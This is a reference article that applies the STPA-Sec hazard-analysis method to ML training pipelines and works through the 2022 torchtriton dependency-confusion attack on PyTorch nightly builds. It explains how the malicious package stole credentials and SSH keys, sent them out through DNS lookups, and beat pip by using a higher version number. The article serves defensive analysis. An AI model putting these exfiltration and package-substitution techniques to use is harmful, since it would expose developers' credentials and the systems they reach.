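# Compromised machine-learning frameworks and dependencies in training infrastructure

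## How training software is put together, and what STPA-Sec looks for

A machine-learning framework is a library of code for building and training models. PyTorch, which began at Facebook, is the best known. Many other programs are used around the framework to install packages, test and publish code, assign jobs to machines in a cluster, record what ran, and make finished models available to users. Engineers call this work MLOps, short for machine learning operations, and the programs MLOps tooling. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces MLOps to DevOps, the practice of automating the steps from writing code to running it as a service. MLOps adds continuous training, because a model needs retraining as conditions change.

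Much of this tooling is open source and shared. Competing laboratories install the same packages from the same servers, so a person who tampers with one package can reach many of its users at once. Attackers can also get in through an unmodified tool that somebody left reachable from the internet.

### One training job, from install command to served model

Suppose an engineer wants to adapt a language model to her company's documents. She starts in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code she can run piece by piece, often on a remote machine with a graphics processor (GPU). To install a framework, she types a command that includes its name. The package installer (for Python, usually pip) looks up the name on a package index, a server that stores packages by name, and downloads what it finds. Anyone can open an account on PyPI, the public index for Python, and publish packages there.

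The installer usually fetches more than one package. The package she named is a direct dependency of her project. The packages it needs, and the ones those need in turn, are transitive dependencies, and she may never have heard of most of them. All of these packages get the same permissions as her own code. Python executes a package's code when a program imports it, and some packages also run a setup script during installation.

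A package's name does not reliably identify it. Companies often keep private packages on their own index, and if an attacker publishes a package with the same name on PyPI, an installer that checks both indexes may install the attacker's copy. Security researchers call this dependency confusion, and in December 2022 it reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds through a package called torchtriton. A common precaution is version pinning, in which an engineer lists the exact version of each package in a file so that the installer does not automatically pick up new releases. A stricter form also records a cryptographic hash of each package file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. Pinning gives little protection unless it covers transitive dependencies, and it does not help if the pinned version is itself compromised.

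Once the code works, the engineer moves it from the notebook to a shared repository. A build pipeline, a set of automated jobs also called CI/CD, then tests the code and bundles it with its dependencies into an image that any machine in the cluster can start. The open-source projects she depends on have build pipelines too, and these often end by uploading a new release to the package index. An automated upload needs a credential, commonly a publishing token, which is a secret string that lets anyone who has it, including someone who stole it, release new versions under the project's name.

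The engineer now submits her job to an orchestrator, a program such as Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray that assigns work to the machines in a cluster. The orchestrator finds free GPUs, starts the image on each machine and restarts whatever crashes. Because it is designed to run other people's code, anyone with permission to submit a job can run code on the cluster's machines.

On those machines, the framework trains the model by reading data, computing how wrong the model's outputs are, and adjusting the weights, the numbers that make up the model. It periodically saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint involves deserialisation, which turns stored or received bytes into program objects. Some formats hold only numbers, but Python's built-in general-purpose format, pickle, also lets a file specify functions to call during loading, so opening a checkpoint from a stranger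 can run code chosen by that stranger.

While the job runs, an experiment tracker records its settings, code version and results. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, notes that such records let a team roll back when performance degrades. The finished weights go to a model registry, a catalogue of model versions that marks which ones may go into service. In the survey's workflow, a model passes automated performance tests and a manual review before release. An inference server then loads the approved weights and answers users' requests.

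### Why anyone would attack it

The job above needs cloud credentials to fetch its data, reads that data, writes the weights, and runs on GPUs that are expensive to rent. Malicious code in any of its dependencies has the same access as the job, without having to break through anything else. Even an attacker with no interest in machine learning can sell the credentials or mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs.

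*Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force security team on three commercial platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. X-Force assumed that an attacker had already logged in with valid credentials. The attacker could then poison training data, steal models and data, and reach production pipelines and the data stores connected to them. Such credentials leak easily. The paper also reports that the security firm SpiderSilk found a single misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, that exposed credentials and opened the company's code repositories.

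The survey also criticizes most earlier studies for covering one family of attacks at a time, such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to fool a model, and for treating each phase of a model's life as independent. The phases share infrastructure, so a credential leaked from a notebook may give access to the registry, and a package that enters through the build pipeline ends up on the training machines. These connections are a reason to use a method of analysis that starts with the whole system.

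### From accident research to security

STPA-Sec is one such method, which comes from the study of accidents. Engineers traditionally analysed safety by dividing a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the estimates. Nancy Leveson, of MIT's aeronautics department, instead based her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on systems theory, which developed after the Second World War to deal with systems whose behaviour comes from the interaction of their parts. In STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce limits on a system's behaviour, whether or not broken parts caused that failure.

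*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example of a system that failed even though every component worked. Car ferries on the coast of Washington state came to a standstill one day because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

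STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis technique built on this model. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Young and Leveson extended it to deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. They presented their case to a wider audience in *An integrated approach to safety and security based on systems theory* (2014). They argued that safety and security engineers both try to prevent losses, and that the main difference is the intent of whoever causes the loss, which defenders may never learn. In one of their examples, a crew fires on a friendly aircraft after mistaking it for an enemy. The crew may have lost a signal or received a false one from an adversary, but the unsafe command is the same in both cases, and many of the same measures would have prevented it.

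### The four steps, on a train

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) applies STPA to the automatic doors of a train, using two steps after some preliminaries. Later teaching material divides the method into four steps, which fit the train example just as well. This material includes *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) and, for STPA-Sec, *Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS* (Khan, 2019).

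First the analysts settle on losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything the people with a stake in the system value: a life, money, a secret, a mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only one of them. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose which way the wind blows, but they can do something about the release of radioactive material. On the train, the losses are injuries to people who fall out, whom a door hits, or who cannot escape in an emergency. There are three hazards:

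- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open when the train is away from a station or out of line with the platform.
- H-3: people cannot get out during an emergency.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the commands they issue (control actions) and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a person or a program. In the train example, it is the software that commands the doors to open or close. Every controller also has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it commands. A person's process model is a mental picture, while a program's is a set of stored values, such as one that marks the doorway as clear. The diagram shows who may command whom, but an arrow does not guarantee that a command will be carried out. A training pipeline also has a control structure, and its controllers include tools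 such as the installer and the orchestrator.

In the third step, the analysts ask under what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard, and they look for four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the train doors | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | No command to open the doors for an emergency evacuation | H-3 |
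| The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard | A command to open the doors while the train is moving | H-2 |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | A command to close the doors before passengers have finished getting on and off | H-1 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The closing command stops before the doors have shut completely | H-2 |

A statement of an unsafe control action has to include its context, because a command to open a train's doors is harmless at a platform but dangerous between stations. It also has to point to a hazard. Thomas marks doors staying shut at an ordinary stop as not hazardous because his list of losses doesn't include inconvenience, but the case would be hazardous if the railway had listed it. The analyst then restates each unsafe control action as a constraint that the system must enforce, such as "the doors must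 remain closed while the train is in motion." When the analysis concerns an adversary, this is a security constraint.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe command provably complete. That claim covers only the categories, so a team can still miss unsafe commands that belong in them. Young and Leveson concede that no list of unsafe commands can be proven complete, since nobody has a formal model of an entire system and its environment.

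In the last step, analysts look for scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur. For example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because its process model shows the doorway as clear. The model could be wrong because a sensor failed, the signal arrived late or corrupted, or the designers never provided a signal. A scenario can also begin with a correct command that the doors fail to carry out. STPA-Sec differs from the safety version only in this step, where it adds deliberate acts, such as interfering with the sensor, to the possible causes.

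### How this differs from a list of vulnerabilities

Security teams more often work from lists of known vulnerabilities. A vulnerability, in everyday usage, is a flaw in a particular version of a particular program. Public databases give each one a number, and a scanner compares the list with what a company has installed. This is useful, but it finds only what someone has already reported, and a malicious release that appeared an hour ago has no entry. Dependency confusion needs no coding error in the installer, which fetches a package by name as its makers intended. An analyst using STPA-Sec would ask under what conditions the command to install a package becomes dangerous, whether or not anyone had found a flaw.

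Zhang and colleagues use STRIDE to sort threats to machine-learning systems into six types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) and match them with controls. This approach starts with what an attacker might do. Young and Leveson start with the structure that let the system become vulnerable. They reason that defenders have some influence over that structure and little over the attackers.

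For training software, the benefit of STPA-Sec's extra effort is less certain than its advocates suggest. Fleming, in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec*, grants that approaches that start from threats work well for ordinary IT systems, but finds them insufficient where software acts on the physical world. A training cluster is much closer to ordinary IT. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older hazard analyses, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost, but they are describing their own method, and mostly its record in safety. For security, Young and Leveson had only promising case studies in 2014, and a comparison with professional attack teams was still to come.

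Few people have applied the method to model development. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. Five dealt with security as well as safety. Only two modelled the development process as well as the finished system's operation, and both were about self-driving vehicles. Qi and colleagues regard this as a gap, because a model can fail as a result of its training or data, which an analysis of the product in use does not cover. They propose an extension, DeepSTPA, with control loops for each stage from data preparation to deployment, and demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake for cars.

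CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a related method for analysing accidents that have already happened. It uses the same accident model as STPA-Sec but works backwards from a known loss to the controls that should have prevented it. *Cyber Safety* (2015), from the MIT research consortium MIT-(IC)3, applied CAST to the theft of payment-card data from the retailer TJX, an attack that lasted more than a year and a half. The analysis first defines the hazard, a system that allows unauthorised access to customer information. It then sets out the system's security requirements and draws the control structure, and turns to the events of the break-in only in the fourth step.

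## The training pipeline drawn as a control structure

In her training job, the engineer typed a few commands and her tools issued many more. An analyst using STPA-Sec can treat each of these tools as a controller and work out when its commands become dangerous. The losses, hazards and control structure below were constructed for this reference, as were the unsafe control actions here and in later cases, unless the text names a source. Several of the parts come from published analyses.

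### Who counts as the controller in earlier work

When researchers have applied STPA to machine-learning development, the controller is often a person. In DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues tried on an emergency brake, the developer controls the stages before deployment. Their examples of unsafe control actions at those stages are an incomplete reward function (the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training) and a wrong choice of hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training). These are honest mistakes, and none of the five unsafe actions in the brake example involves training software that does something other than what the developer specified. Covering development also makes the analysis more demanding, and Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA high in time, cost and difficulty, and plain STPA low.

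In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used STPA to look for social and ethical risks in systems that generate images from text. They also used an older method that breaks a system into parts or steps and scores the risk of each possible failure. After interviewing eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such systems and holding workshops with 15 artists, they separately analysed how a team prepares the training data, how it combines the model with others in a product, and how artists use the result. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, which suggests that a small STPA is practical. The team calls the work illustrative. It chose these three areas, which don't include the training run, because they had the most public information.

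Two other projects use STPA-Sec itself. Parada's (2023) MIT thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its recommendations are general because the field is so broad, and its abstract does not mention installers, build pipelines or orchestrators. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) focus on attackers who feed false readings to a model already in use, for example through a compromised glucose meter. They consider such attacks the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect, and they exclude failures that arise earlier in a model's life.

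The medical study covers software dependencies through a questionnaire about each device's reliance on firmware, operating systems and external libraries. The analyst then looks up the answers in a public database of known vulnerabilities. A library is therefore a possible way in for an attacker, but it does not issue commands. Other work with STPA-Sec also looks at systems in operation, such as the drone swarm in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026).

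The closest precedents for treating infrastructure software as a controller come from engineers who keep large websites running. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes how the company's reliability engineers adopted STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise, participants draw the control structure through which engineers respond to an outage. Nolan (2020) applies STAMP's terms to a single tool, a cloud autoscaler, which issues commands based on measurements. In his example, it keeps at least three virtual machines running, adds more when processor use exceeds 60 per cent, and waits two minutes between changes.

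Research on software supply chains covers many of the same tools without calling them controllers. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) sorts threats to build pipelines by type. *SoK* (2024) models a supply chain as a graph of artifacts, steps, resources and actors. The graph has no cycles, which suits tracing where a file came from but means it cannot represent feedback loops. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Attacks* (2026) is closer to STPA-Sec's order of work because it assumes that the attacker has already found a way in and concentrates on how the pipeline then behaves.

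No published STPA or STPA-Sec analysis seems to treat the MLOps tools themselves as the controllers. However, the search was limited, and a company may have done such an analysis privately.

### Losses and hazards

Four losses cover the cases in this reference:

- L1: a model behaves as its developers did not intend.
- L2: secrets, data or weights leak.
- L3: computing time is lost.
- L4: outsiders come to harm through the infrastructure.

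L4 is included because a hijacked build pipeline can pass malicious code to everyone who installs its output, and a hijacked cluster can attack other networks. The organisation that owns the machines may not notice either of these.

The hazards are states that the organisation can do something about:

- H1: unreviewed code runs with training credentials (leads to L1, L2, L3 and L4).
- H2: a computation other than the specified one updates the weights (L1, L3).
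- H3: a released package or model does not match its reviewed source (L1, L2, L4).
- H4: an unauthorised party can command the cluster (L1, L2, L3 and L4).

The list leaves out "a malicious package exists on PyPI" because, like the wind at the nuclear plant, that is outside the organisation's control. The organisation can, however, control whether the package runs in the same environment as its credentials.

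Code counts as reviewed here if the organisation, or someone it has deliberately chosen to rely on, has approved that exact version. The definition doesn't require reading every line of every transitive dependency, because almost nobody does that. Even so, many training clusters would fail to meet it on an ordinary day. H1 is still a valid hazard, but most unreviewed packages are harmless, so H1 alone does little to help a security team decide what to fix first.

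Two uncompromised runs of the same training code can produce slightly different weights, because GPUs do many additions in parallel and the rounding depends on their order. In H2, "the specified computation" therefore has to mean the same algorithm, data and settings, and an investigator cannot detect H2 just by repeating the run and comparing the files bit by bit. H2 also excludes the well-known attack of poisoning the training data before the organisation approves it, because the program then performs exactly the specified computation and still produces a bad model. That is a data security problem, and this analysis covers the tools.

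For a package, the "reviewed source" in H3 is the code in the project's repository. For a model, it is the code, data and settings that the organisation approved for the run.

### Seven controllers

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI systems using case studies that include an insulin injector and a warning system for sepsis in premature infants. It defines a controller as "an algorithm, a person, or an organization" that can make decisions or act to control something. This definition is broad enough to include a company and its package installer in the same diagram. The table lists the commands each of the seven controllers gives, the feedback it receives, and what it assumes to be true.

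| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering organisation | Approve code and packages; issue and revoke credentials; order training runs; release or withdraw models | Code reviews, test results, run records, security alerts | The tools run what staff approved, and only staff hold the credentials |
| Package installer | Choose a version and a source; download and install packages; run their setup scripts | Listings from the package index, error messages, and hashes if someone has recorded them | A name and a version identify the intended package |
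| Build pipeline | Start build and test jobs; assemble images; publish releases | Notices of proposed or accepted changes, test results | Whoever triggered the job had permission, and the build machine is clean |
| Orchestrator | Start, place, restart and stop jobs | Free GPUs, machine health, job status | Whoever submitted the job may run code, and the image is the approved one |
| Training program | Load data and checkpoints; calculate updates and apply them to the weights; save checkpoints | Size of the model's errors, hardware faults | The framework's functions calculate what their documentation describes |
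| Experiment tracker and model registry | Record runs; store model versions; mark a version as ready for service | Results and files from jobs, approvals from staff | The record describes the run that produced the model |
| Inference server | Load weights; accept or refuse requests; run the model | Incoming requests, messages between its own processes, errors | The registered weights are safe to load, and internal messages come from its own processes |

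The entries describe typical tools, and a careful organisation will have stronger checks in some rows. The organisation sits at the top because it can, in principle, overrule all the others. The others do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, the build pipeline calls the installer, but the orchestrator also depends on the installer's choices because the image contains them.

Much of the feedback in the table shows whether a command finished, but much less shows whether it ran what someone had approved. For example, the tracker's records are the organisation's main view of a training run, but the training program supplies them. If someone has tampered with that program, the records may still look normal.

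The table also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a roof repair, where the builders can put up a fence on the roof but not on the neighbour's house. Similarly, PyPI and the projects that publish on it are outside the boundary for a company that trains models. For the maintainers of an open-source framework, their own build pipeline is inside the boundary and the companies that install their releases are outside it. Later sections cover both cases, so "the engineering organisation" sometimes means a company and sometimes a group of maintainers.

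### One command, four ways to go wrong

A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the kind, the action, the context and the hazard. An example is "*the orchestrator* (controller) *gives* (kind) *the command to start the training job* (action) *when the image contains a package that nobody has reviewed* (context) *[H1]* (hazard)."

The other three kinds apply to the same command.

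| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The orchestrator does not start the training job when the organisation has ordered a clean run to replace a model in service that does not match its reviewed source | H3 |
| Given | The orchestrator starts the training job when the image contains a package that nobody has reviewed | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The orchestrator starts the training job before the check of the image's package hashes has finished | H1 |
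| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The orchestrator keeps restarting the training job after the organisation has withdrawn its approval of a package in the image | H1 |

One kind can produce several entries. Giving the start command is also unsafe when the person who submitted the job isn't authorized to use the cluster (H4), or when the job will resume from a checkpoint that someone has altered (H2).

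The row for the command not given looks contrived because none of the four hazards describes an ordinary outage. A job that never starts wastes time, which is L3, but a control action is unsafe only if it leads to a hazard. Thomas's train-door example has the same issue when the doors stay shut at a normal stop. An organisation that worries about sabotage by delay could add a fifth hazard, such as "the cluster cannot run approved jobs", which would make this row easy to fill.

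Duration is also hard to define for an orchestrator's start command, because starting a job takes only a moment but the command usually remains in force. If the job crashes, the orchestrator restarts it until someone cancels it. Some jobs also install packages each time they start, so an overnight restart can bring in a release published after the engineer went home.

The entry for the command given translates into the security constraint that the orchestrator must not start a job unless every package in its image has passed review. This is hard to enforce because, as the table of controllers shows, the orchestrator receives reports about machines and jobs but usually none about what is inside an image. One remedy is for the build pipeline to sign approved images cryptographically and for the orchestrator to reject all others. The signatures give the orchestrator the missing feedback, but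 the constraint then depends on the build pipeline, which has its own unsafe control actions.

### Four causal routes

The last step of STPA-Sec is the search for causes. Four routes are enough for the cases in this reference, and the start command can illustrate all of them.

An attacker can replace the controller's own code, for example by altering the orchestrator so that it skips the signature check. The unsafe command then comes from the real orchestrator through the normal channel, and the altered program may also falsely log that the check took place. Defenders need evidence from outside the orchestrator, such as a comparison of the installed program with a known good copy.

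An attacker can forge a command without changing the controller's code. With an engineer's stolen password, he can submit a job as that engineer, and the orchestrator starts it as designed. The forged command is the organisation's order to run the job, one level above the orchestrator. If the orchestrator requires no credentials, the attacker hardly needs to forge anything, because it accepts every order as genuine. Checking the orchestrator's code would find nothing wrong in either case. The defence is to require credentials, make them harder to steal, and limit what each one permits.

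False or missing feedback can also lead an intact controller to give a dangerous command. The pipeline might accept an image as clean because an attacker has tampered with the scanner's report, or because the scan crashed and the pipeline treats a missing report as a pass. Designers may also never have provided the feedback, as with the orchestrator that receives no information about an image's contents.

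Finally, the controller's process model can be wrong even when its feedback is accurate. A valid signature on an image proves that the build pipeline produced it. If the orchestrator's rule treats the signature as proof that someone reviewed the contents, the rule is mistaken, and a better signature will not correct it. Nolan's autoscaler can fail in the same way. If an attacker mines cryptocurrency on the existing machines and pushes processor use above 60 per cent, the autoscaler's rule treats the high use as legitimate demand and adds machines, which the owner pays for.

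False feedback usually produces a wrong process model, so the last two routes need a rule to separate them. The test here is whether the controller received accurate and sufficient feedback. If it did and still gave the unsafe command, the cause is the process model. Some cases will remain debatable, because people can disagree about how much information was enough.

A route describes one step at one controller, but a real attack usually takes several steps. A malicious package might replace part of a build pipeline's code and steal a publishing token, which the attacker then uses to forge the command to release a new version. Thousands of installers fetch that version because their process models treat any package with the right name and version as the right one. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Attacks* separates the attacker's way in from the harmful behaviour that follows. This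 distinction is useful here because better token protection would break the chain in the middle, even if nobody learned how the first package got in.

### Is the installer really a controller?

One could object that pip is an actuator rather than a controller, because it only carries out the engineer's decision to install a framework, much as a motor moves a train's door. Leaving actuators out of the list of controllers would also shorten the analysis, which matters if each additional control loop takes as much effort as Qi and colleagues' ratings suggest.

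STPA can treat the installer as an actuator. Crombie (2025) divides the scenarios that lead to losses into those linked to unsafe control actions and those with other causes. Qi and colleagues describe the second group as cases where the system executes a command improperly or not at all. On that view, dependency confusion belongs to the second group, because the engineer gives a reasonable command and the installer fetches the wrong package.

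But this leaves out the decision that mattered. The installer applies rules to the information it receives from the indexes to select which packages and versions to fetch and which index to use, so it would be hard to argue that the engineer chose all those packages herself. The installer's role fits Rismani and colleagues' description of a controller, which includes both a method for making decisions and a process model.

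The choice affects what the analysis finds. If the installer is an actuator, the command to examine is the engineer's, and the natural constraint is that she must check what she installs. But she can do little to check packages she has never heard of. If the installer is a controller, the unsafe control action is that *the installer installs a package from the public index when the organisation keeps a private package of the same name [H1]*. This happens because each name identifies only one package in the installer's process model. The corresponding constraint is that the installer must take each private package only from the private index. The people who design and configure installers can enforce this constraint.

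If engineers have pinned every package by version and hash, the installer has almost nothing left to select, and "actuator" becomes a fair description. Whoever wrote the list of pinned versions selected them instead. Often that was the same installer in an earlier run, because engineers tend to generate such lists automatically and refresh them when they want newer versions. In that case, the refresh is the step to examine for unsafe control actions, because the installer is selecting versions again.

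The cases below therefore treat the installer as a controller whenever it can choose a version or source. The same test applies to the other tools. An orchestrator chooses which machine runs a job and when to restart it, so it is a controller, while the GPU that performs the arithmetic is not.

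## PyTorch: the nightly dependency of 2022 and the build machines of 2023

In the last week of 2022, people installing PyTorch's nightly builds, which are automatic snapshots of its newest code, got the wrong copy of a required package from pip. The package, torchtriton, was PyTorch's own build of Triton, a language and compiler for GPU operations. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own index and had not registered the name on PyPI. Somebody else registered it there and uploaded a copy containing a malicious program.

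PyTorch's maintainers learned of the upload at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December and published a warning the next day. They told anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip since 25 December to uninstall both the build and torchtriton immediately. Users of the stable release were safe because torchtriton supported new features that only the nightly builds had.

It is not entirely clear when the exposure ended. In *PyTorch*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ducklin says the malicious package was replaced at 08:38 UTC on 30 December, eight hours before PyTorch says it heard of the problem. Pacific time is eight hours behind UTC, so the two times may well refer to the same moment.

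PyTorch renamed its torchtriton package to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the old name to PyTorch.

### What the program took, and from whom

The program first gathered details about the machine, including its host name, user name, current directory and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and often include cloud credentials. It then read the list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the folder that holds SSH keys (files that let a person log in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes.

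The program sent the data out through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name such as pytorch.org. It cut the data into pieces, put each piece in front of a domain name the uploader controlled, and looked up the result. The lookups reached the uploader's server, which could reassemble the pieces. Ducklin points out that some networks filter other outgoing traffic strictly but let DNS lookups through. He guesses that the program limited the size and number of files because an unusual number of lookups might attract attention.

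None of this happened until some code imported triton, which PyTorch does not do by default. That probably protected fewer people than it seems, because PyTorch had recently announced version 2.0 and invited users to try its new torch.compile function, which makes models run faster, in the nightly builds. On GPUs, torch.compile relies on Triton, so people who installed a nightly to try it were likely to import the package.

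SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reports that BleepingComputer, a technology news site, counted more than 2,300 downloads. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* gives the exact figure as 2,386. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports over 3,000, compared with about 1.5 million downloads of the main torch package in the same period. Neither count measures the number of victims, since an automated job can download the same package many times, and a machine on which nobody imported triton lost no data. But Ducklin notes that people who install nightlies tend to be developers, who may have keys to their company's build and production servers.

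The uploader claimed to be a security researcher. A note on the package's PyPI page said that this was not the real torchtriton and that its purpose was "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". A user quoted the note in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. A notice on the domain that received the data falsely stated that the program sent only metadata, such as the host name, when it also copied SSH keys.

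SC Media reproduces an apology that the uploader gave on 1 January. The uploader said they had reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December and to other affected companies, and had deleted all the data. They explained that the program took more than host names and user names because, in earlier research, those had often been too little to identify the affected company. Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx replied that calling yourself a researcher doesn't give you permission to do this. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion, another security company, thought the upload crossed an ethical line but didn't consider it malicious, because the uploader had reported the problem before it became public.

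Wiz notes that nobody had verified the deletion and advises affected users to replace their credentials. Ducklin's analysis gives another reason to do so. The program encrypted the data with a key stored in the program itself, so anyone who recorded the lookups in transit could have read the data, and the uploader cannot delete those recordings.

### How pip chooses between two indexes

According to *pip install*, the manual page from pip's maintainers, PyPA, the installer checks all the indexes in its configuration, gives none of them priority, and selects the best match by version number. Stufft (2023) describes the same procedure in *PEP 708*, a proposal he wrote two months after the incident. PyTorch's explanation of the incident, that the "PyPI index takes precedence", is therefore wrong, as is a similar explanation from Wiz.

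The usual command for installing PyTorch nightlies made pip search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI. In a forum thread that Yadav (2022) started on 8 December, another user posted pip's log from such a command. The log lists PyPI, an index for Google's Colab notebooks, and PyTorch's index. PyPI also had a stable version of torch with a lower version number, but pip took a nightly build numbered 1.14.0 from PyTorch's index. If PyPI had taken precedence, people could not have installed the nightlies this way.

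The uploader therefore needed a higher version number than PyTorch's, and adamcysec reports in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* that the uploader chose one. LinuxSecurity identifies the malicious version as 3.0.0. Anaconda's *torchtriton*, a catalogue page for a different installer, lists genuine builds numbered 2.0.0. The table uses simplified forms of these numbers to show the result of pip's rule.

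| Version on PyTorch's index | Version on PyPI | Version required | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | None | Any | PyTorch's copy |
| 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 | Any | The copy on PyPI, which has the higher number |
| 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 | Exactly 2.0.0 | PyTorch's copy, the only one that qualifies |
| 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | Exactly 2.0.0 | Either copy |
| 2.0.0 | 0.0.1 | Any | PyTorch's copy |

When both indexes offer the chosen version, pip treats the two copies as interchangeable because, according to PyPA, "otherwise the versions would differ". An attacker who copies both the package name and version number can therefore get past a requirement that pins only the version number.

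The last row corresponds to PyTorch's repair. Adamcysec reports that PyTorch gave its placeholder the version number 0.0.1. If PyPI took precedence, pip would have installed the empty placeholder instead of the working package, and the repair would have broken the nightly builds.

Pip's developers had known about this behaviour for years. According to Adamcysec, the debate over whether it was a security flaw or the intended design dates to February 2018. The maintainers replied that changing it would be difficult and that volunteers were doing the work.

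### The unsafe command

In STPA-Sec terms, the unsafe control action is that *the installer installs torchtriton from PyPI when the nightly build needs the package of the same name from PyTorch's index [H1]*. H1 is the hazard that unreviewed code runs with training credentials, and the PyPI package searched for credentials.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the incident under "Software Compromise", although the uploader had not altered pip, PyTorch's code or PyPI's servers. Nobody had forged a command either, since the engineer had asked for a nightly build. The remaining possible causes are bad feedback and a wrong process model.

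The listings from both indexes were accurate, and pip had the address of every file, but its process model treated packages with the same name as the same project. Stufft explains that each index is a separate namespace, so a name identifies a package only within one index. Python's installers, however, merge all the namespaces into one.

This is better described as a process-model error, because pip had the information that the sources differed but applied a rule that ignored it. It could also count as missing feedback, because nothing in the listings showed whether the two copies belonged to the same project. Stufft argues that no fixed rule would always be right, since some people combine indexes on purpose, for example to add builds for particular hardware, while others need to keep them apart.

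For security, the installer must still take each private package only from the private index. It must also stop if it cannot determine which index a package should come from.

PyTorch's maintainers were also at fault, because they encouraged people to search two indexes while leaving the package's name unregistered on one of them. The rule for them would be never to release a build that needs a package whose name strangers could register on an index their users also search. This rule is much easier to follow, and PyTorch's fix met it for this package.

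### Defences on the installing side

Stufft observes that the defences available in 2023 all required users to take extra steps, so most people would remain exposed even if they knew about the problem.

Recording hashes is the strictest of these defences. In the procedure Stufft describes, the installer discards every file whose hash is not on the project's list before it compares version numbers, so a higher number does not help the attacker. The main drawback is upkeep, especially for nightly builds, because a new one appears every day. If an engineer had generated the list on 27 December with the usual command, it could also have included the malicious file's hash, and pip would then have accepted that file.

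A company can instead direct its installers to a single index of its own, which holds its private packages and copies of the public ones it needs. One participant in *Dependency notation including the index URL*, a discussion among Python developers, had used devpi to run such an index for more than five years. The participant's company eventually discovered that a public project had taken the name of one of its private packages, and that this had done no harm. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs recommended the same approach to SC Media, but said that it takes a lot of work and fails if a developer's machine is misconfigured. With this approach, the index rather than the installer chooses between packages with the same name, so the index must prefer the private one.

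PyTorch partly adopted the single-index approach. The install commands in *Pytorch release 2.0*, an announcement of a test version, use only PyTorch's own index. The developers later removed the extra index from their package tests in *Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels*, although their stated reason was to catch faulty builds. But *Installing TorchDynamo*, from PyTorch's documentation for version 2.0, still told users to use PyTorch's index alongside PyPI. In February 2023, a user in *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch* wrote that the page about torch.compile recommended installing torchtriton itself that way.

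Reserving a name on PyPI protects users even if they do nothing. According to a reply in the forum thread about the incident, this is the common approach, and NVIDIA does the same for its GPU packages. The owner has to reserve every private name, which makes those names public. Stufft warns that an index may refuse names that are too generic, or forbid people to register names they don't intend to use. The placeholder is only as secure as the account that owns it. PyTorch could have avoided the problem by publishing the real package on PyPI, but adamcysec says the file was too large.

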